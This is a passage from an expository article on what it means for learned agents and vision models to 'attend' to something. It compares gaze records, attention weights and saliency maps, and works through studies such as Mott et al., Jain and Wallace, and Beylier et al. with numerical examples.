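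People also make consistently shorter saccades than the models and have a stronger tendency to look at the centre of an image. They often make a long jump to a new region and then explore it with short ones, a pattern the models showed no more than a random policy does. A model incurs no penalty for a long jump, whereas a long human saccade takes more time and lands less accurately.

Some of the similarities have causes unrelated to attention. Scanpaths often reverse when they run into the edge of a picture, and Hassler and colleagues explain most of the models' reversals this way. The preference for horizontal and vertical jumps probably reflects how objects are arranged in photographs. The comparison also lacks a common scale, because the recordings can be measured in degrees of visual angle but the models' fixations only in pixels. A resemblance to human scanpaths is therefore weak evidence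 that the models select information as people do. Whether human gaze is a fair standard for game-playing agents is a separate question.

Models trained on the same task from different random starting points also differ in where they look. When given the same sequence of past fixations, they preferred next fixations that were on average at least 20% of the image's width apart. Several ways of looking evidently work about equally well, so an observer can't deduce an agent's gaze from its task and has to record it.

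### What a record of gaze can establish

Gaze is closer to attention than position is, because an agent can choose where to look separately from everything else it does. An agent may stand on a tile because that tile is on the way to another one. In Shang and Ryoo's games, moving the window changes only what the agent observes, so if the window moves to the ball, it is probably because observing the ball was useful in training.

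This argument depends on a learned policy choosing where to look. Hassler and colleagues list 23 earlier systems that look at images in steps, and 8 of them pick each fixation by a fixed rule, such as looking wherever the network is most uncertain. The gaze in these 8 systems still depends on the network's state, but the designer chose the rule that turns this state into a fixation.

Gaze is as easy to record as position and is also available at every step, so an observer can see when it changes.

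The best argument for gaze as a measure of attention is that it limits what information the agent can receive. If an agent has a 20-pixel window and no blurred view of the rest, then at any one step 94% of the screen cannot affect it except through memory. *Policy-based Foveated Imaging and Perception* (Xiao, Ackermann et al., 2026) describes a camera whose hardware imposes a similar limit. Its sensor has 200 million pixels, too many to read out at full detail and video speed, so it sends a low-resolution picture of the whole scene and fine detail from only one region, which a learned policy positions.

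A record of gaze can rule out some of the information an agent might have used. If a small object has never been inside the sharp region, the agent cannot have acted on its fine detail. It is much harder to infer that the agent used whatever was at the fixation point.

### From the fixation to the information used

An agent's fixation point may not be where the useful information is. The FoAViS models avoid fixating the very edge of an image, but they can still sample it from a fixation point slightly further in. This gets more from the same number of samples, because 53% of them fall outside the picture when a model fixates the middle of an edge, and 75% do when it fixates a corner. Someone who plotted only the fixation points would see an empty border around every image and might wrongly conclude that the model ignores it.

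Peripheral vision widens the gap. The FoAViS model correctly identifies 58.8% of ImageNet photographs after the central glimpse, before it has chosen anywhere to look. Its three chosen fixations add a little less than ten percentage points. In Catch, the widest patch of each glimpse was as wide as the whole screen, so the agent could receive a coarse trace of the ball while looking elsewhere. In Xiao and colleagues' camera, the policy chooses its next target from candidate objects in the low-resolution picture, so the periphery also affects where the gaze goes.

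An agent with memory can act on something it is no longer looking at. For example, it may look at an enemy, turn to the path ahead, and then step aside because of the enemy while its gaze is on the path. An observer could count the last few fixations instead of only the current one, but would then have to decide how many to count, and the resulting focus would cover much more of the scene.

An agent may look straight at something without using it. On ImageNet, the model trained on random fixations and the model trained with its own policy can follow the same scanpath over the same photographs, yet one scores 66.3% and the other 68.5%. Their gaze is identical, so the difference must come from how each network uses the glimpses. Hassler and colleagues also illustrate a failure on a picture that contains a 9 among letters. After the central glimpse, the model gives 9 a probability of 73%. It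 then fixates the same spot three times and answers 8 with 85% probability. The gaze record shows the repeated fixations but not how the model interpreted what it saw.

Some fixations may not reflect any interest, because the agents in these experiments have to place their sensor somewhere at every step, even when no view would help. For example, the corridor agent's sensor, which faces an empty floor tile, may have stayed where an earlier action left it.

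Finally, most learned agents have no gaze. An ordinary Atari agent receives the entire screen at once, and a Go program receives the entire board. A network's attention weights, which some researchers describe as its gaze, don't move a sensor. To give an agent a real gaze, a designer has to decide how large the window is, how much the agent can see outside it, where the window can move and often what reward the agent earns for a good view. Each of these decisions can change where the agent learns to look. To study an existing full-screen agent this way, a researcher would have to train a new agent with a restricted view, and the recorded gaze would belong to the new agent.

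## Attention as the weights inside the network

An agent that receives the whole screen at once has no gaze, but its network may still weight some parts of the screen more heavily than others. Researchers with access to the network can read these attention weights at every step, without changing the scene or retraining the agent. However, the network must have an attention layer, and many networks don't have one.

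### How a network computes the weights

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott et al., 2019) describes an Atari agent whose attention layer is simple enough to follow by hand. The agent's first layers reduce the 210 × 160 pixel screen to a grid of 27 × 20 cells. For each cell, the network computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key is used for matching, and the value is the information the cell supplies if it is selected. Both also encode the cell's position. The agent's memory from the previous step produces a query, a list as long as a key.

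The network first compares the query q with the key kᵢ of each cell i. It multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products, which gives the cell a score:

sᵢ = q · kᵢ

A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Finally, the network multiplies each cell's value vᵢ by its weight and adds up the results:

answer = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ

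The rest of the agent receives the answer, and the attention map is a picture of the weights.

Suppose that only three cells of the corridor matter, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and that each value is a single number.

| Cell | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score counter | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Enemy | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 3 | 0.73 |
| Path ahead | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 8 | 0.72 |

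The answer is about 1.45. The score counter has two thirds of the weight and would be the brightest cell on the map, but its value is zero, so it contributes nothing. The enemy and the path contribute almost equally, although the enemy's weight is nearly three times as large. For this reason some researchers plot each weight multiplied by the size of its value.

The counter's only effect is to take weight from the other cells, because the weights must add up to one. If the network left the counter out of the softmax, the enemy and the path would have weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the answer would triple to 4.35. A cell with no information in it can therefore still scale down what the other cells contribute.

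### An Atari agent with a bottleneck

In many networks, information can reach the output without passing through the attention weights. Mott and colleagues prevented this by giving the part of their agent that chooses actions nothing from the screen except four answers like the one above, each from its own query. A query with its weights and answer is called an attention head.

The agent played well despite the bottleneck. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 407% on a scale where 100% is human performance, compared with 285% for a similarly trained network without attention.

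The maps mostly highlighted things a human player would care about, such as the player's own figure, enemies, power-ups and the score. Some patterns were less obvious. In Ms. Pacman, one head's weights ran along the paths the player could take next. In Space Invaders, spots of weight that Mott and colleagues call "trip wires" appeared on either side of the player's ship, and the agent dodged when a bullet crossed one. A map of objects would leave these spots out, because they mark places where nothing has happened yet.

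The queries come from the agent's memory, so the weights can change with what the agent is doing as well as with what is on the screen. This resembles top-down attention in people. On seven games, Mott and colleagues compared the agent with a version whose queries were the same at every step. The median score was 541% for the agent and 275% for the fixed-query version, although the latter did better at Seaquest, where enemies arrive in a regular pattern.

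To check that the weights were connected to the agent's actions, the researchers pasted a fish into the Seaquest picture at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The weights shifted to the fish, and the agent moved towards it and fired. The fish existed only in the picture, so the shot could not destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again. This is a single illustrated episode, but the agent could react to the fish only through its attention heads.

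Mott and colleagues also made perturbation saliency maps of the same agent, blurring one spot at a time and recording how much the output changed. In Ms. Pacman, the policy was most sensitive to the area around the player, and the value estimate was most sensitive to paths further ahead. Each of these areas matched the weights of a different attention head. In the network without attention, the value estimate depended mainly on the score display.

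This agreement is good evidence that the weights in this agent mark information it uses. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had measured the agreement instead of comparing the maps by eye on example frames. The saliency maps also showed which head served the policy and which served the value estimate, something the weights could not show.

### Passing on only the top-ranked patches

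Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every cell contributes a little. Suppose one of the 540 cells has a weight of 0.5 and the others share the rest equally. Each of the others has less than 0.001 and looks black on the map, but together they have as much weight as the bright cell. Mott and colleagues tested whether the faint cells mattered by setting every weight below a tenth of the head's maximum to zero and rescaling the rest. In the four games they tried, the agent played about as well as before, so it was probably not relying on the faint cells. Anyone studying another agent would have to run the test again.

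*Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) describes an agent designed to avoid the problem. AttentionAgent shrinks the screen to 96 × 96 pixels and cuts it into 529 overlapping patches, each 7 pixels wide. Every patch has both a key and a query, so the network computes a table of 529 × 529 weights. Each row adds up to one, which Tang and colleagues compare to a patch dividing a single vote among all the patches. Each column's total is the vote that patch has received. The controller, a small network with memory, receives only the coordinates of the centres of the ten patches with the most votes, which amounts to 20 numbers per step and no information about what the patches contain.

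A sharp cut-off like this prevents ordinary gradient-based training, so Tang and colleagues used an evolutionary method, which tries many variants of the network and builds on the best. The resulting agent has only 3,667 parameters. It averaged 914 points in a car-racing game that counts as solved at 900, and 1,125 in a fireball-dodging game that counts as solved at 750.

In the racing game, the selected patches were mostly on the edges of the road, and they moved to the bends before the car turned. In the other game, they were on fireballs and monsters, but also on the panel at the bottom of the screen, particularly the picture of the player's face. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller used the panel as a fixed reference point for judging how far away the fireballs were.

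Hard exclusion supports a stronger claim about what the agent ignores than soft weighting does. If a patch is not among the ten selected, its coordinates do not reach the controller. The agent's design therefore guarantees that repainting that patch will not change the action at that step, as long as the same ten patches are selected in the same order. With soft weights, repainting any cell could change the action, and only a test can show whether the change is negligible.

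The condition about the same ten patches matters because all 529 patches vote. A patch outside the top ten can still affect which patches are selected, so it can influence the agent even though the controller never receives its coordinates. The controller may also ignore some of the coordinates it does receive. The top ten is therefore more reliable for ruling information out than for showing what the agent used.

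*Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tang and Ha, 2020) describes an experiment that shows how misleading the selected patches can be. Tang and Ha replaced the grass beside the racetrack with random noise and trained a new agent from scratch. The agent got round the track, though not very well, and selected only patches of noise. It seems to have steered by how many of the selected patches were on each side of the screen. The list of patches is a correct record of what the controller received. But someone reading it as a list of what mattered would conclude that the agent was ignoring the road, when it seems to have been following the gap between the patches.

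Pinto and Tavares (2025), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, go further. Their agent divides the image into regions of similar colour and sends the controller only the centre of one region. This is about as close to having a fixation as a network can come without moving a sensor. In the same two games, the agent did at least as well as a retrained AttentionAgent, with 62% fewer parameters. Pinto and Tavares explain that the controller doesn't need to know what is at the location because the agent always selects the same kind of thing.

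### What a cell of the map stands for

When researchers lay an attention map over the screen, they assume that each cell of the map stands for the patch of screen beneath it. This is true of AttentionAgent, whose patches are raw pixels. In most networks, however, the layers before the attention layer mix information from neighbouring patches.

The extent of the mixing can be calculated from the filter sizes that Mott and colleagues list. Neighbouring cells of their grid are 8 pixels apart, but each cell draws on a square of the current frame about 36 pixels wide. The layer that produces the keys and values also has a memory, through which information can spread by one cell per step. After about 20 steps, a cell could in principle contain information from the opposite side of the screen. A bright cell over an empty corridor might therefore supply information about an enemy next to it, or one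 that was there a moment ago.

Experiments on text suggest that mixing matters in practice. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) measured the rank correlation between the attention weight on each word and the output's sensitivity to that word. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely. On film reviews, the correlation was about 0.37 for a network that reads the text in both directions before applying attention, so each position can contain information from every word. It was about 0.65 for a simpler network that processes each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspect that mixing causes the difference.

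Researchers usually respond by altering the pixels to test the particular network. Mott and colleagues made saliency maps this way, and these agreed with the attention maps, which suggests that the mixing in that agent was mostly local. Designers can also reduce the problem by applying attention early, as in AttentionAgent, but then the network has to select patches before it has recognised any objects.

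### Different weights with the same output

Jain and Wallace's second objection started a long dispute. They argued that if an attention map explains an output, a very different map should produce a different output, but they found that it often doesn't. In one example, a network judged a film review negative, with most of the weight apparently on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace then searched for weights that were as different as possible but left the output unchanged, and found a set that emphasised "was" instead. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output for this review by a median of only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1.

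In the corridor example, the network's answer was 1.45. It would get the same answer with a weight of 0.82 on the counter, none on the enemy and 0.18 on the path. The enemy is the second-brightest cell on a map of the original weights, but it is black on a map of these.

Jain and Wallace also found exceptions. In a network that detected diabetes from hospital notes, changing the attention weights did change the output for patients it had classified as diabetic, probably because a few words in their notes were decisive.

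Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the evidence about weak correlations but dispute the search for alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights for each text with parameters it learned together with everything else, but Jain and Wallace varied the weights independently of those parameters. The same objection applies to the Atari agent. Many different weightings of a frame's 540 cells would give the same answer, but the agent could never compute most of them, because it has to produce all 540 weights from a query of 72 numbers.

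To check whether the networks needed attention at all, Wiegreffe and Pinter also fixed the weights so that every word counted equally. For sorting news articles by topic, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Shuffling the weights is bound to have little effect in such a case, and they conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". For diabetes the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the learned weights helped somewhat there.

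They then trained complete networks to imitate the original outputs while keeping their attention weights as far as possible from the original ones. This is a fairer test, because one set of parameters has to work for every text. They found such networks, though the attention weights were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found text by text. On film reviews, one network matched the original's accuracy with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.41 nats between the two sets of attention weights (the maximum is 0.69).

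Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave each set of weights to a simple network that considers every word in isolation:

| Weights supplied to the simple network | Diabetes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From the imitating network | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network on both tasks. The imitator's weights helped much less, and on film reviews they were worse than giving every word equal weight. The exception was a task about types of anaemia, where both sets helped equally. The original weights therefore contained some information about which words matter, even though another network could produce the same outputs without them.

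Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which describes how the network reached its output. They think their results don't rule out attention weights as plausible explanations, but should worry anyone who wants a single faithful one. Later evidence suggests the problem depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same adversarial training failed to produce alternative weights on two tasks, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

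For agents, the dispute seems to matter most when the attention weights are only one of the paths by which input affects the action, or when the agent doesn't need them. A researcher can easily test whether the agent needs them by setting all the weights equal and running it again.

### High weights on empty background

Large vision models cut an image into patches and represent each patch as a token, a list of numbers that every layer updates. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that these models' attention maps often have sharp peaks on plain background, such as sky. In one large model, about 2% of the tokens were roughly ten times larger than the rest, mostly where a patch looked much like its neighbours.

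These tokens had lost much of the information about their own patches. Darcet and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell where in the image a token came from, and it was right for 42% of ordinary tokens but only 23% of the large ones. The large tokens were much more useful for identifying the whole image. Given a single token, another classifier could name an aircraft's type 79% of the time if the token was large and 17% if it was ordinary. The model had apparently learned to store information about the entire image in the tokens of patches it could spare. A high attention weight on such a token from a patch of sky therefore doesn't mean that the model is using information about the sky.

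The remedy was to give the model a few spare tokens, called registers, that do not belong to any patch. Models trained with registers did not develop the large tokens, and their attention maps were smoother, with little or no loss of accuracy. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes a way to remove the large tokens from an existing model by editing the activity of the neurons that create them.

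Vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text, have a similar problem. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that one such model, LLaVA-1.5, put high weights on the same few irrelevant patches whichever word it was processing. Removing these patches made little difference to its answers. Their tokens have extreme values in a few known positions of their lists of numbers, so a researcher can find and discount them before reading the map.

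How far to trust the weights also depends on the layer. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VisiPruner*, hid the 10% of image tokens with the highest weights from LLaVA-1.5 and tested it on questions about photographs. Hiding them in the first two layers left accuracy at 62.0%. Hiding them in layers 9 to 15 lowered it to 54.1%, while hiding the 10% with the lowest weights had almost no effect. An attention map from the middle layers would therefore have been a fairly good guide to what the model needed, but one from the early layers would have been useless.

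In the first layer, hiding every image token lowered the model's average score on four benchmarks from 72.6 to 65.2, but moving all the image's attention weight onto one randomly chosen token made no meaningful difference. This layer seems to need somewhere to put the weight, and the token's content seems to hardly matter. The score counter in the corridor similarly affected the answer without supplying any information.

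Small agents may not have this problem. In the model family that Darcet and colleagues studied most closely, only the three largest models developed the large tokens. An agent built on a big pretrained vision model could well inherit them.

### Gaze heads in vision-language models

The Atari agent has four attention heads, but a vision-language model can have more than a thousand, and averaging them all would hide any that follow a particular object. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) looked for heads whose weights shift with what the model is describing. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with 1,152 heads, and comic strips with six panels in a row. They asked the model about each panel in turn and measured how much weight each head put on that panel. A head's gaze score is the average of these six measurements, so a head scores high only if it puts a lot of weight on whichever panel the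 question is about.

The 100 highest-scoring heads also followed the model's narration. When the model described a strip from left to right, their weights stayed on the first panel while it described that panel, then moved to the second within a few words of the description moving there, and so on through the last panel.

Gandikota and Bau then took control of the weights. In these 100 heads they forced all the weight on the image onto one chosen panel, leaving the question and the other heads alone. Another language model judged which panel the resulting answer described:

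| Heads redirected | Answers that described the chosen panel |
|---|---|
| The 100 gaze heads | 83.1% |
| Random other heads | 14.6% |
| All 1,152 heads | 0.9% |

Guessing would work 16.7% of the time. Redirecting all the heads made the model produce nonsense, and redirecting only the five best gaze heads worked 36% of the time. When the model was asked to describe "this panel" without being told which one, the 100 heads determined its choice in 79.4% of cases. Heads that earlier researchers had picked for their large or concentrated weights on the image were less effective, which suggests that how a head's weights change is more informative than how large they are.

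The method also worked on ordinary photographs, though less well with small objects. When these heads' weights were forced onto an object, the model named it 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for other heads. Three other families of models had similar heads, with success rates between 63% and 69%. The two LLaVA models reached only 35% and 39%, and Bunny reached 8%. In these three models, the image-processing part had not been trained together with the language model. Gandikota and Bau suggest this may explain the lower rates, but they have not tested it.

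These models described pictures and answered questions. A model that operates a computer or a robot produces actions instead, so its heads may behave differently. Researchers could apply the same procedure to such a model, for example by asking it to click each button in turn, finding the heads whose weights follow the request, and checking whether redirecting those heads changes where it clicks.

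A follow-up study shows that high weights are an imperfect way to find the heads that matter. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave the same model strips of panels that each contained a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a particular shape. They copied individual pieces of the network's activity from one run into another, ranked the heads by how much this changed the answer, and kept the top 32. Copying the queries of these 32 heads moved the answer to the intended panel in 74.0% of cases, compared with 64.2% for the 100 heads chosen by gaze score. Of the 32 heads, 23 were also among the 100.

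The researchers could also separate where a head's weights go, which is all an attention map shows, from what information the head retrieves. Copying the queries made the model read a different panel of the same image. Copying the values didn't change where the model read, but made it report the letter from the other image in 93.7% of cases.

When Gandikota and colleagues blocked the 32 heads' access to the image, the model still gave the right letter 88.2% of the time, because other parts of the network had already extracted the letter while processing the words of the question. The success rate fell to 2.6% only when the researchers blocked that route as well. The heads' weights can be enough to steer an answer without being necessary for it, and a map of those weights would not have shown the other route.

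## Attention as what the action depends on

Most agents have neither a movable sensor nor an attention layer, but every agent has inputs and outputs. Another definition, which therefore applies to all agents, is that an agent attends to whatever its output is sensitive to. Erasing the enemy or the score counter in the corridor tested for this sensitivity.

Researchers measure sensitivity in three main ways, all of which produce saliency maps. They calculate the effect of a tiny change to each pixel (gradients), make a visible change to the image and run the network again (perturbation), or divide the network's output among the pixels that produced it (layer-wise relevance propagation).

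### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one input changes slightly. If making a pixel brighter by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02, the gradient is 2. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) explains how to map the gradients of an image classifier with a single backward pass through the network. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at".

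For an agent, the output can be the value of an action. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses such gradients in training. It keeps the pixels with the largest gradients and masks the rest to help the agent learn which regions matter.

An output can depend on a feature even when its gradient with respect to that feature is close to zero. Suppose the corridor agent waits whenever the enemy is at least faintly visible. Once the enemy is in plain view, making it slightly fainter doesn't change the action, but removing it would. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports this kind of near-zero gradient in a large image classifier and suggests that it appears only after the network has learned a feature well. If so, gradients may be least informative about the features an agent has learned best.

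### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps hard to interpret and used a larger change instead. They blur a small patch of the current frame, most strongly at its centre, and run the network again with the same memory of earlier frames. The patch's score is half the squared change in the policy's outputs:

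S = ½ Σₐ (u(a) − u′(a))²

Here u(a) is the network's raw output for action a, before softmax turns the outputs into probabilities, and u′(a) is the same output after the blur. Suppose the raw outputs for moving forward and waiting are 2.0 and 0.0, and blurring the enemy changes them to 1.0 and 0.5. The outputs change by 1.0 and 0.5, the squares of these changes add up to 1.25, and the score is half that sum, 0.625. Repeating this at every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 × 80 frame takes 256 runs and gives a map of the whole frame.

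Greydanus and colleagues chose raw outputs because they gave sharper maps. But the probabilities depend only on the differences between raw outputs, so a blur that changed the outputs from 2.0 and 0.0 to 3.0 and 1.0 would score 1.0, more than the blur in the earlier example, without changing the policy. Mott and colleagues compared probabilities in their version of the test, which avoids this problem. Their formula gives about 0.067 for the blur in the earlier example and zero for this one.

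The best evidence for the method comes from agents whose focus the researchers had set in advance. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert player and coded the expert's most probable action as a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame. For control agents, these pixels held random values. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps differed clearly in all three games, and the hint pixels stood out for the agents that could use them. When 31 students judged which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy, 35.5% chose the control agent from video alone and 58.1% after seeing the maps.

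A result from Pong is harder to interpret. One agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the agent lined up this shot, the map highlighted its own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the approaching ball. Greydanus and colleagues explain that the ball and the opponent move predictably, so the agent needs little information from any one frame. But the agent also has a memory, and the blur affects only the current frame, so it may have been working out the ball's position from earlier frames. In that case its action still depended on the ball, and the low score means only that it did not need to see the ball in the current frame.

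### Policy maps and value maps

A network that produces both a policy and a value estimate has a saliency map for each. The two can look very different, because something can affect future reward without making one action more attractive than another.

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from the driving game Enduro. Their network separately computes the value of the situation and the advantage of each action, meaning how much better or worse the action is than the situation's overall value. The gradient map for the value highlighted the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The map for the advantages showed little while the road was clear, because steering made no practical difference, but it highlighted a car immediately in front.

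Greydanus and colleagues found a similar split in Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Good players dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. As their agent began to do this, the value map highlighted the far left of the wall for about 70 frames, while the policy map mainly highlighted the ball and the paddle. A claim that the agent is attending to the tunnel should therefore name the output it refers to, since it would be true of the value output but mostly false of the policy.

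### Explaining one chosen move

Even a policy map mixes the effects on every action. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, wanted to know what mattered for the action the agent chose. In their chess example, White moves a bishop to trap a black rook and queen. Removing White's queen lowers the value of every move about equally, so it changes the value estimate a great deal but has nothing to do with the choice of this move. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive. Earlier methods highlight both White's queen and that pawn.

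Their method, SARFA, starts from the values the agent gives to its possible actions and turns them into probabilities with softmax. It then calculates two quantities for each piece:

- Δp is how much the chosen action's probability falls when the piece is removed.
- K = 1 / (1 + D) measures how little the removal changes the other actions relative to one another. D is the KL divergence between their probabilities after and before the removal, leaving the chosen action out.

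The score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2KΔp / (K + Δp), which is low if either is low.

Suppose an agent values three moves at 2, 1 and 0, and chooses the first. The table compares the effects of removing three different pieces, using natural logarithms.

| Role of the piece | Values after removal | Fall in the chosen move's value | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps every move equally | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
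| Supports the chosen move | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Holds back the third move | 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

SARFA removes the first piece from the map, whereas a method that measured only the fall in the chosen move's value would keep it. SARFA is less successful with the third piece, which still scores about three quarters as high as the second, so the correction reduces the influence of rival moves but does not eliminate it.

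Puri and colleagues tested whether the maps help people. Forty experienced players each received 15 chess puzzles. They solved 57% without a map, 72% with SARFA's maps, 41% with maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method, and 25% with maps that scored the fall in the chosen move's value. (Puri and colleagues describe these last maps as marginally better than none, which is inconsistent with their figures.) The experiment shows that SARFA picks out pieces useful to a human solver. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's terms, this makes the maps plausible, but it doesn't establish that they are faithful to how the chess program reached its move.

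### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation makes no change to the picture. It starts with the network's output and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a portion. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same at every layer, so that the pixels' scores add up to the output. In the usual rule, each neuron passes its relevance back in proportion to what it received:

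Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the next layer. If neuron j has a relevance of 8 and two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to it, their shares of that relevance are 6 and 2.

Bach and colleagues point out that many ways of dividing the total keep it constant, including some that make no sense. In one of their examples, every input counts as evidence for the network's output, whatever that output is.

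Relevance propagation also measures something slightly different from the other two methods. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) says that it explains the output itself, while gradients explain how the output varies with small changes to the input. A pixel can contribute to the output even if changing it slightly would make no difference.

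In their Breakout experiments, they trained six agents, saved each one 200 times during training, and computed relevance maps for every saved version on the same game frames. They scored each object by dividing its share of the relevance by its share of the screen's area, so an object with 20% of the relevance and 1% of the area would score 20. Relevance rose first on the ball and a little later on the paddle. After about 50 of the 200 saves, it also began to rise on the tunnel at the side of the wall, around the time the agents started digging tunnels.

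Lapuschkin and colleagues then repeated the analysis with gradients. The gradient maps gave no weight to the tunnel at any stage and were strongest beside the ball rather than on it. According to the researchers, this is because gradients mark where the ball would have to be for the predicted values to change most. Someone using only gradients would have missed the change of strategy.

### Pong with a second ball

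Maps of single frames are hard to compare, so Lapuschkin and colleagues' idea of adding up relevance by object was useful. Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, developed it into a set of measures and tested them on three versions of Pong. The first was the ordinary game. The second added another ball that earned no points. In the third, the agent gained a point each time it hit the extra ball and lost a point each time it missed, and the extra ball passed through the opponent's paddle.

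The researchers trained 50 agents on each version with A2C, an algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together. For each agent, they collected 150 game inputs in which every object was visible and none overlapped. They found the neurons in the last hidden layer that carried 90% of the relevance for the agent's choice, and traced each neuron's relevance back to the pixels of the input. The hierarchical-attention measure is the average relevance of an object's pixels. It excludes pixels with no relevance and gives more weight to the more relevant neurons. A second measure, combinatorial attention, records which objects a neuron responds to together, such as a ball and a paddle.

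Agents trained on the first two versions attended most to the ordinary ball, while those trained on the third slightly favoured the extra ball. Surprisingly, agents trained on the second version still attended somewhat to the extra ball, though it had never earned them any reward.

To see whether this affected the agents' play, Beylier and colleagues set up 100 situations in which both balls reached the agent's side at the same moment, too far apart for the paddle to hit both. The more an agent attended to one ball relative to the other, the more often it chose to hit that ball. Agents from the second version sometimes went for the worthless ball, as the measure had suggested.

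Agents trained on the third version also attended more to the displayed scores. The researchers therefore repeated the choice test with all 861 combinations of displayed scores and found that the scores influenced which ball the agents hit. One group turned towards the extra ball when its own displayed score approached 40, just short of the 41 points that end the game. Another group's preference depended on whether the opponent's score was above or below 10. The researchers standardised each agent's results before comparing them, so these patterns don't show how large the effect was.

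### Attention trajectories

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) documents that researchers usually examine a few maps from one trained agent and describe a strategy, often without testing it. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Beylier, Selder and colleagues instead follow an agent's attention through training and check the results against its behaviour. Their attention profile sums the relevance of all the pixels in each object, whereas the 2024 measure averaged it. They compute the profile on a fixed set of 50 inputs, so any change in it must come from a change in the network.

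The study compared four learning algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman, with ten agents for each algorithm in each game. A2C and PPO learn a policy directly. DQN and QR-DQN learn the values of actions and store past experience in a replay buffer to train on it repeatedly. The profiles differed between algorithms in all four games, even when the agents' scores were similar.

Breakout gave the clearest result. Early in training, every algorithm's attention moved from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, before the agents' play had noticeably improved. DQN and QR-DQN agents later returned to the bricks, which ended up with about 60% of their attention, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. Weak play alone doesn't explain this difference, because QR-DQN scored about 400 points, as A2C and PPO did, while DQN scored about 200.

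When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, a weakness that the profile had revealed but the game scores had not. A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

Replay buffer size seems to be part of the cause. With larger buffers, attention to the bricks rose from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each average comes from only three agents.

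Beylier and colleagues also returned to their three versions of Pong. Attention developed in the same order in each, from the displayed scores to the balls, then to the opponent's paddle and finally to the agent's own. The last shift coincided with a rise in performance. In the third version, the agents now clearly preferred the extra ball, and swapping the colours of the two balls did not change this preference.

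The final experiments used a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. The agents received pictures and proprioception, which is information about the body, such as joint angles. In one task, the agent had to use a joystick to drive a remote-controlled car into a parking space. It attended mostly to proprioception while it learned to reach the joystick, then shifted to vision once its reward depended on parking the car.

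In the other task, the agent had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a screen. The agents relied more on proprioception than on vision. The buttons never moved, so the agents could have learned where to reach without looking at them. Agents trained with buttons that moved by up to 10 centimetres paid more attention to the buttons. Beylier and colleagues take this as support for the idea that the first group depended too much on fixed positions. The comparison is weaker than the one in Breakout, because the agents with moving buttons hardly learned the task, averaging −4.5 points against 76.4 for those with fixed buttons. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones.

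### Where sensitivity falls short

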